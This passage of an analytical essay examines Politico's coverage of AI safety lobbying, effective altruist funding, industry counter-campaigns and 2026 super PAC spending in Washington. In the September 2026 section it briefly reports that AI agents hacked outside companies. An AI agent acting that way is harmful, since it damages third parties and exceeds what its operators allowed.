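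Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel at CAIS's lobbying arm, the CAIS Action Fund, told Bordelon that AI's risks "remain neglected" and that development could outpace efforts to deal with them. In his answer, he explained why the group lobbied but didn't address who would gain from the rules.

### Buterin's gift

In March, Bordelon wrote about a much larger sum in *The little-known AI group that got $660 million*, which covered the Future of Life Institute. The institute is known for its March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in advanced AI development. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it cryptocurrency worth $665.8 million, according to InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*. The institute's revenue the year before was $482,479.

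Buterin's gift consisted of Shiba Inu tokens, which few people were buying, and he thought the institute could sell them for only $10 million to $25 million. The institute raised nearly $500 million from them, according to a summary of The Block's report, *Vitalik Buterin questions political pivot by AI safety group*. Buterin later criticized the institute for moving from technical work to cultural and political action, so the description of a tycoon buying influence in Washington fits him poorly.

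The institute spent $180,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and said its limit was $1 million a year. US tax law restricts how much a charity may lobby, regardless of its wealth. A year of lobbying at that limit would have used about 0.15 percent of Buterin's gift.

By the time the article appeared, most of the money had also left the institute's own accounts. Its *Statements of Financial Position* show net assets of $537.1 million at the start of 2022. That year it gave $372.7 million to other charitable organizations and lost $150.8 million on its investments. At the end of 2023 it had total assets of $1.8 million. The institute says it still covers its deficits from an endowment, so some of the grants probably went to affiliated organizations that hold money for it.

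Assets are therefore a poor measure of lobbying power, though they can pay for other kinds of influence. The Future of Life Institute's *2023 Annual Report* (2025) puts its 2023 spending at $16.3 million, including $2.2 million for policy research, outreach and advocacy. Its grants included $500,000 to Tristan Harris's organization, the Center for Humane Technology, partly for "messaging cohesion within the AI xrisk community". Little of this spending would appear in a lobbying report. By 2025 the institute was spending $46.2 million a year, including $5.8 million on media and outreach.

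InfluenceWatch, citing Bordelon's article, reports the objection that the institute's policies would limit open-source models, making it hard for start-ups to compete and so protecting the largest companies. The institute says on its *Finances* page that it takes no money from Big Tech or AI companies and that Buterin has no part in its decisions. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the companies are paying for its positions, but it doesn't address the objection about start-ups, because a rule can help large companies that never paid anyone to propose it.

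### What each side spent

The Technoskeptic mainly complained that Bordelon's February article made $100,000 a quarter seem alarming without telling readers what companies spent. That criticism was fair, but the magazine's own estimate was much less sound. It calculated that opponents of regulation were outspending safety groups by at least 200 to one, by taking the $957 million that all organizations lobbying on AI in 2023 spent on lobbying of every kind and assuming that a fifth of it paid for lobbying against AI rules. Those organizations included the AFL-CIO, the NAACP, several universities and the safety groups themselves.

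Lobbying disclosures allow a narrower comparison. *Who is spending the most lobbying on AI policy?* (Henshall, 2024), published in TIME, gave 2023 totals from OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks money in politics. The Center for AI Policy later published OpenAI's spending.

| Organization | Federal lobbying in 2023, all issues |
|---|---|
| Amazon, Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft | More than $10 million each |
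| Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association | $2.7 million |
| OpenAI | $380,000 |
| Future of Life Institute | $180,000 |
| Mozilla Foundation | $120,000 |
| Center for AI Policy | Close to $100,000, all in the last quarter |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $80,000 |

Companies report one total for all their lobbying, so nobody can tell how much of Amazon's money went to lobbying on AI. But the four largest companies together spent more than $40 million, while the three safety groups spent about $360,000. Even if only a tenth of the companies' money went to lobbying on AI, they outspent the safety groups by more than ten to one. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told Henshall that big tech companies outspent all of civil society, including academia, by "five to one, ten to one". He also thought the official figures understated the companies' efforts,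 because the law counts only direct discussion of specific laws and regulations as lobbying.

OpenAI is a better comparison because AI is its whole business. In 2023 it spent about as much on lobbying as the three safety groups combined. It roughly tripled that spending to $1.13 million in 2024, while CAIP, by Legis1's count, spent a total of $483,720 from December 2023 to the first quarter of 2025.

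Corporate spending has kept growing. Washington lobbyists received a record of almost $130 million for AI work in 2025, and some of the biggest increases came from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying of all kinds in the third quarter of 2026, Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*.

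### The industry campaign

By May 2024 Bordelon was describing a setback for the safety groups. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* described a loosely coordinated campaign led by IBM and Meta, which also included the chipmaker Nvidia, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, some smaller start-ups and the network of the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. Its members told lawmakers that AI was less an existential danger than a business opportunity, and that strict safety rules would hand America's lead to China.

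The argument about China is stronger against some rules than others. If a permit took a year to obtain, American companies could lose their lead to Chinese firms that were close behind and faced no similar delay. The reports that Executive Order 14110 required would hardly have slowed anyone. Senator Rounds had made the argument to Bordelon in 2023, before the campaign Bordelon described in May.

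AI companies disagreed about licensing. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and Sam Altman had called for a federal licensing regime. Meta opposed one. It gave its models away, and a developer cannot easily withdraw a published model if a regulator later demands it. Meta's opposition fits poorly with the theory that the biggest technology companies were behind the push for licensing, but it is compatible with the narrower claim that licensing would help OpenAI and Anthropic.

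Congressional staff and advocates told Henshall that companies which supported regulation in public tended to ask for voluntary or very permissive rules in private. But Divyansh Kaushik, of the advisory firm Beacon Global Strategies, said most companies were trying to strengthen national security or competitiveness, though "obviously, the bottom line is important".

### Did the lobbying change lawmakers' minds?

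Bordelon wrote that the campaign had "already caused key lawmakers to back off some of their more worried rhetoric". His main example was Ted Lieu, who in 2023 had said he was "freaked out" by frontier models. Lieu now co-chaired the House AI Task Force and said being scared was not enough to justify legislation: "I would need to know what is the threat or the harm".

But Lieu's doubts were at least six months old. Bordelon himself had reported in December that Lieu was unconvinced at the film screening in November 2023. Companies may have been lobbying Lieu by then, but in May he attributed his doubts to safety advocates' failure to tell him what harm a law should prevent. One of the advocates' sympathizers, who was appalled by the companies' lobbying, agreed that the movement had failed to explain the risks clearly.

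The evidence is somewhat better for Jay Obernolte, the task force's Republican chair, because the lobbying came before his statement. After months of conversations with IBM and its allies, he called licences for frontier AI "the wrong path" and said his colleagues had become "much more realistic". However, lobbyists often spend their time with members who already agree with them, so showing that IBM changed Obernolte's mind would require an earlier statement in which he favoured licensing.

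Senator Todd Young said that the more people learned about AI models, the more comfortable they became with "the steps our government has already taken", which included Executive Order 14110. Akin Gump's *"Group of Four" Call on Appropriators to Fund AI Safety Institute* (2024) records that in January 2024 Young had also joined Schumer, Rounds and Heinrich in asking for $10 million for the new AI Safety Institute. The same four senators made up the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, whose roadmap for AI policy lists "potential doomsday scenarios" among the risks that led them to form it. Because Young was content with the existing measures, it is hard to call his position a retreat, but he saw little need for stricter ones, which was a defeat for CAIP's proposals.

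Other people in Washington shared Bordelon's view of the campaign. In ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*, lawmakers and lobbyists judged the industry's effort a success because no legislation regulating AI was advancing. But Congress had not passed such a law before the campaign either, and Henshall noted that little time remained before the presidential election. This evidence is not enough to support Bordelon's word "caused". Lobbying probably strengthened doubts that many lawmakers already had and made it easier for them to do nothing.

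The timing of the "new wave" is also doubtful. OpenSecrets found that the number of organizations lobbying on AI rose from 158 in 2022 to about 460 in 2023, then hardly changed in 2024. Most of the companies and trade groups had therefore arrived while Bordelon was writing that effective altruists dominated Washington's approach to AI. According to Public Citizen's *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC*, corporations and their trade groups hired 85 percent of the lobbyists who worked on AI issues in 2023. The safety groups were thus heavily outnumbered before Bordelon reported that they had lost the upper hand, though the corporate lobbyists did not necessarily all oppose safety rules. Many worked for insurers, carmakers and other businesses with no obvious interest in whether frontier models were licensed.

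### How Politico described the two sides

One reader of the May article complained that Bordelon treated industry lobbying as business as usual and philanthropy as "weird and possibly nefarious". Bordelon's wording gives the complaint some support. Politico's headlines called the safety groups "AI doomsayers" and their opponents "AI lobbyists", and he wrote that the safety side had tended to operate "under the radar". The December feature was harsher and used religious language. Bordelon didn't use comparable language for people who thought advanced AI was safe or that China was about to win.

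But he also scrutinized the companies, so the charge that he investigated only philanthropy is wrong. In November 2023, before either safety group had filed its first quarterly report, he and Hailey Fuchs published *AI Policy Yields a Goldmine for Lobbyists*. His story about the AAAS fellows followed in December. In May 2024 he called the companies' campaign a "new influence web" and identified the wealthy interests behind it.

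Foundation money also merits closer examination because its influence can be harder to see. A lawmaker who meets a Meta lobbyist knows whose interests are at stake, but one who takes advice from a Horizon fellow may never have heard of Open Philanthropy. This justified much of Bordelon's curiosity about the fellowships. It applied less to CAIP and CAIS once they had registered as lobbyists, and it did not justify leaving the companies' totals out of the February article.

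## Safety advocates under Trump, and the political use of the reporting

On September 13, 2024, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, to demand an account of RAND's work on Executive Order 14110. Bordelon had reported four months earlier that industry had gained the upper hand over safety advocates, but Cruz cited his older articles about the advocates in six footnotes to the letter, which the committee published.

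He changed some of what he took from Politico's reporting. He called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning firms like Anthropic and OpenAI, and cited Bordelon's February 2024 article on lobbying. In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Bordelon had described a foundation financed by Moskovitz and Tuna, with ties to leading AI firms. It was fair to question those ties, but the foundation had given money to OpenAI and did not spend money on OpenAI's behalf.

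Cruz also wrote that the foundation had given RAND $16 million for work on AI risk. But Bordelon had reported that about two-thirds of the money was for biosecurity, in a passage that Naked Capitalism reprinted in *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023). Cruz wrote that Matheny had "openly admitted" RAND's part in drafting the order, but Bordelon's source was a recording of an internal meeting.

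The charge of censorship originated with Cruz, who argued that section 4 of the order would let the government determine "what content Americans can see and share", and that RAND had already helped the Biden administration police social media. His evidence was two Homeland Security contracts for research on misinformation and two RAND papers, one of which proposed requirements for content moderation. This is evidence that RAND studied misinformation for the government, but it has little to do with the reporting rules in section 4.

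Cruz's complaint was also nearly the opposite of the one Bordelon had reported. The critics in Bordelon's reporting feared that the network would distract Congress from misinformation and other near-term harms, while Cruz accused RAND of being too eager to regulate misinformation.

Cruz gave RAND two weeks to explain its role, name everyone who had advised the government on the order and list its federal contracts on misinformation or AI. A year later, a Fox News article in which RAND defended its role offered better evidence of intent than Cruz's letter did. It quoted Matheny telling an effective altruist audience in 2017, when he was a senior official in the intelligence agencies' research arm, that government posts offered "a lot of low-hanging fruit" and that even "fairly junior positions" could carry great influence.

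### Losing access in 2025

In February 2025, weeks after Trump repealed Biden's order, Vice President J.D. Vance told a Paris summit that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". A month later NIST told partner scientists to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* In June the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

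Goldman (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda hands Silicon Valley the win*, reported for Fortune that "accelerationists", who want AI built and deployed as fast as possible, had "almost entirely displaced" the people who worked on AI ethics and safety under Biden. She was writing after a July event at which Trump signed his AI Action Plan before an audience of technology executives. She counted among the displaced both experts on algorithmic fairness and researchers who warned of existential risk, the two camps that Bordelon had shown competing for Congress's attention in 2023. Goldman guessed that if they returned, it would be "because something goes wrong—and the public pushes back".

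Politico's reporting that year covered narrower subjects. It noticed changes of wording at Britain's AI Safety Institute, which had just replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security", as Tech Brew (2025) noted. Pluribus News credited Politico with reporting that major AI companies were lobbying for light national rules that would override state laws. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* cited a Politico story on how Anthropic and OpenAI had expanded their lobbying. According to Gizmodo, Politico also found that Anthropic had spent $910,000 on lobbying in the second quarter of 2025, nearly three times as much as in the first. Anthropic, which favoured safety rules, was becoming a substantial lobbyist while safety advocates were losing allies in the executive branch.

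Safety advocates kept some allies in Congress. In May the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, as the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* records. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes how Republican opposition defeated it. Senator Josh Hawley attacked the proposal early, 17 Republican governors wrote against it, and Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, helped break up a compromise that Cruz had negotiated with Senator Marsha Blackburn. Most of these Republicans were defending state authority and children's safety, so the vote was hardly an endorsement of the argument about existential risk. But the vote, which came three weeks before Goldman's article, suggests that the advocates had lost influence in the White House but not throughout Washington.

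### Sacks and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's AI and crypto czar, accused Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of concealing a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*). Deborah Raji had made a similar argument about licensing in 2023, but she wanted Congress to regulate the harms of existing systems, while Sacks wanted as little regulation as possible.

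Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied by listing the company's federal contracts and its support for the president's AI plan, as Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025) reported. His reply answered the suggestion that Anthropic opposed the administration, but not the charge of regulatory capture.

Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, added that the effective altruist and AI safety lobby had traditionally sided with the left and was angry about its lost influence, Fortune (2025) reported. Soon after the 2024 election, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy had written that his team had looked for right-of-center groups working on catastrophic AI risk for years, and that millions of dollars were available for them but promising projects were scarce. He acknowledged that Moskovitz and Tuna's Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for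 some kinds of right-of-center advocacy, so his team recommended those projects to other donors. One critic replied that Good Ventures supplied about 95 percent of the money the foundation influenced, and that its reluctance would discourage anyone considering work with conservatives. Muehlhauser rejected that figure, particularly for his own team's grants. Krishnan's claim about political allegiance therefore had some basis in the main donors' preferences, although the foundation's staff were trying to work with both parties.

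In November, Sacks claimed that a network he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex" had spent $1 billion turning Americans against AI, as Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*. Sacks's source was Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups concerned with existential risk and traced much of their money to Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried. Bordelon had written about all four, and Sacks's argument resembled the Politico series but did not rely on it.

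Sacks supported his claim with a poll in which 83 percent of respondents in China, but only 39 percent in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The poll cannot show that donors caused the gap, because the two countries differ in many other ways. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, pointed out that people mostly worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the dangers the billionaires talk about. An Open Philanthropy spokesperson said that AI had "enormous potential" as well as unprecedented risks, and that the foundation supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage them.

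Mainly people on the left kept making the original complaint. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, wrote in 2025 that talk of existential risk had often overshadowed material harms in policy fights. It cited Laurie Clarke's Politico story about Rishi Sunak.

### The Washington Examiner follows the fellows

The conservative Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* stayed closer to Bordelon's reporting, and much of it covers the same ground as his October 2023 article. Its reporter used Tim Stretton's quote about the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress", wrote that Matheny "has been described as" a luminary of effective altruism, Bordelon's phrase for him, and repeated Bordelon's account of the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, all without naming Politico.

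The article also described specific policy work, which Bordelon's had not. One Horizon fellow had supported export controls while on the staff of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another had researched them at the Commerce Department. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, had a fellow in his office before he introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American buyers of advanced chips priority over foreign ones. His office did not say whether the fellow had worked on the bill.

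Horizon answered that it takes no policy positions and that host offices direct its fellows' work. It said its fellows and its "many donors" spanned the ideological spectrum, although in 2023 it still depended heavily on Moskovitz and Tuna. By the Examiner's count, nine Horizon fellows had worked for Republicans in Congress and six for Democrats, and the Heritage Foundation had also taken some. These placements don't fit well with the idea of a left-wing network, but a donor seeking influence under any government would also have reason to place people in both parties.

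The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (April 2026) reported on records the newspaper had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. While Matheny worked in the Biden White House, he brought in Ben Buchanan from CSET, his former think tank. Buchanan later helped design limits on chip exports to China, a policy that Anthropic supported. The article quoted Cruz's 2024 letters to federal agencies, in which he wrote that such staff might serve "their organizations' funders and not the American people".

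The records undercut part of that complaint, because the government reimbursed Georgetown every month for Buchanan's salary. Buchanan said that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. Transformer noted that by mid-2025 he was reportedly advising Anthropic, which is a more familiar kind of conflict than being on loan from a university. The Examiner acknowledged that donors often support people who already agree with them. It also reported that in 2025 Moskovitz had moved his stake in Anthropic, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict.

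As Republicans grew more interested in regulating AI, the Washington Examiner looked for effective altruists behind them. Its article *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* traced bills in Republican states partly to the Secure AI Project, whose leader, Nick Beckstead, had spent seven years at Open Philanthropy. A spokesman said that the group was proud to support legislators of both parties and that the public overwhelmingly wanted safeguards. The newspaper's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) raised the possibility that Amy Kremer, a longtime Trump supporter who campaigns for AI rules, was the "witting or unwitting" face of a movement that effective altruists had started. But conservatives had voted down the moratorium for their own reasons, and a shared goal is weak evidence of who recruited whom.

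### The turn to testing

Goldman's guess about a comeback proved fairly accurate. In spring 2026, officials considered Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a national security risk because it was so good at exploiting software flaws. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, whose writer disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, reported that the White House then opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access from about 50 companies to 120. It also reported that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early access to their models, which the renamed safety institute was to review.

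In June Trump signed an executive order under which leading companies agree to share advanced models with the government for up to 30 days, so that officials can look for cybersecurity risks. He had abandoned a nearly identical order two weeks earlier, after Sacks warned that it could chill innovation. The main change was to cut the maximum review period from 90 days to 30.

Politico's *Trump’s AI order is a blow against laissez-faire* (2026) presented the order as a long-term win for supporters of tougher scrutiny, based mostly on those supporters' own predictions. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it gave the safety movement momentum. Bannon, one of more than 60 conservatives who had asked Trump for mandatory vetting, said, "we're going to eat the elephant one bite at a time." Both men had an interest in claiming progress, but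 the trade groups Politico interviewed also expected stricter rules. Caleb Max of the National Artificial Intelligence Association said such measures "typically only get tighter, not looser". The forecast is more credible because opponents share it, though lobbyists can also use alarming forecasts to rally their members.

Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, called Trump's plan functionally identical to Biden's. The comparison holds for voluntary testing before release, which is what he was discussing. But Biden's order had also required developers to file reports, and the voluntary regime Politico described did not restore that requirement. Dean Ball, the main author of Trump's AI Action Plan, worried that the new order would lead to licensing. By mid-June, a clash with the administration had taken Anthropic's models offline, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Government approval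 could therefore matter a great deal even where testing was voluntary.

Politico still mentioned the advocates' funding, describing Carson's group as "backed by a faction of tech billionaires", but now as a detail in a story about policy.

### The attacks of September 2026

In September the leaders of several AI companies, including Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, called for slower development after AI agents had hacked outside companies. Trump told Nvidia's chief executive that the idea of AI taking over was "a hoax". *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reported that the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" and that Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, attributed the push for AI safety to a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused effective altruism of "sanctimonious rhetoric" meant to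 force the military into submission.

A Trump political adviser then wrote a memo that circulated inside the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained it and reported on it in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*. The adviser argued that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and valued "shrimp over families". A section headed "The Anthropic knot" covered Daniela Amodei's marriage to a man who had led a philanthropy dedicated to AI safety. Bordelon had reported her marriage to that man, Holden Karnofsky, in 2023, but so had others, and Curi and Caputo mention no reference to Politico in the memo. The overlap therefore does not establish where the adviser got the material.

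The adviser's case was also much broader than Bordelon's. Bordelon asked whether donors with ties to AI companies were steering policy. The adviser was trying to make a movement look alien to conservatives, and brought up veganism, abortion and rights for "digital minds" without tying any of them to Dario Amodei. Amodei has said he is not an effective altruist, and Daniela Amodei told Wired, "I don't identify with that terminology." Those denials don't disprove the early funding or friendships, but they are relevant to a claim about what the company's leaders believe.

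In *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Forlini (2026) doubted that the campaign was working, citing a Politico poll in which 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. The poll suggests that the attacks had not removed this fear, though a single poll cannot show that they increased it.

*How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), published in October in the conservative student paper The Stanford Review, alleged a "premeditated effort" to win public support for slowing AI. Opponents of a slowdown also organized to influence opinion. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* found that more than 80 influencers had probably been paid to promote largely pro-industry articles, some of which attacked "AI doomers". Most did not disclose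 any payment. One post, marked as an advertisement, named Build American AI, a group connected to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

Meanwhile, the administration kept working on AI risks even as it mocked them. At its first meeting, in October, a body called the Super Intelligence Force commissioned a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of AI models, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*. It also assigned Emil Michael to set up incident reporting.

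### The super PACs

By 2026 much of the fight over AI money had moved into elections. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigns), opposes strict AI rules. Its leaders, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, had told Politico they would try to defeat Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored the state's AI safety bill, according to TechCrunch's *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores*.

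Politico Magazine profiled the two men on July 26, 2026. The profile's opening, which a reader posted under the title *Big Money Moves to Block AI Regulations*, places them "at the helm of the Death Star" and describes a machine trying to obliterate its opponents. Politico attributed the comparison to both friends and foes, and Carson, who also co-founded the rival group Public First Action, had made the same comparison in an interview with NOTUS. The profile describes the industry's operatives in language as colorful as anything Politico wrote about "doomsayers".

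| | Pro-industry groups | Safety-aligned groups |
|---|---|---|
| Known large donors | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, and Greg and Anna Brockman jointly: $25 million each | Anthropic: $20 million |
| Money raised | Leading the Future: more than $100 million at launch, no new donations in the third quarter of 2026 | Public First Action: more than $80 million |
| Super PAC spending by November 6 | $27.9 million | $44.4 million, including populist groups critical of AI |

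The spending totals come from Gage (2026), *The AI Factions*, and the $80 million figure comes from Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*. The safety side and its allies were ahead in this election spending, though in 2023 technology companies had far outspent the safety groups on lobbying, which is a different activity.

Anthropic's gift also changed the argument about corporate interests. Bordelon had inferred a link between safety policy and the leading labs from investments, board seats and a marriage. Now one of those labs was openly funding candidates who favored regulation, while OpenAI's president was funding efforts to defeat them. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counted donors on both sides as "Big AI" and put their combined political gifts at more than $180 million. That total supports concern about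 company money in politics, but the donors' opposing aims are hard to reconcile with a single industry plot for regulation.

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), as summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), reports that the two main networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million on the contest over Bores. Bores, whom the industry network had targeted, lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had co-sponsored the same safety bill. Nathan Calvin, formerly of the CAIS Action Fund and now at Encode AI, told Axios that the attacks had lifted Bores from single digits to within a few thousand votes of winning. Vlasto said that his group would keep backing candidates who supported a national framework.

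According to a Politico story that Gage cited, all 11 candidates targeted by two populist anti-AI groups lost in November. The groups chose their targets, and some of the 11 might have lost anyway. Voters also sided against the industry on 40 of 41 local ballot measures about data centers, though these measures concerned buildings in the voters' own towns rather than the extinction risk that had first brought effective altruists to Washington.
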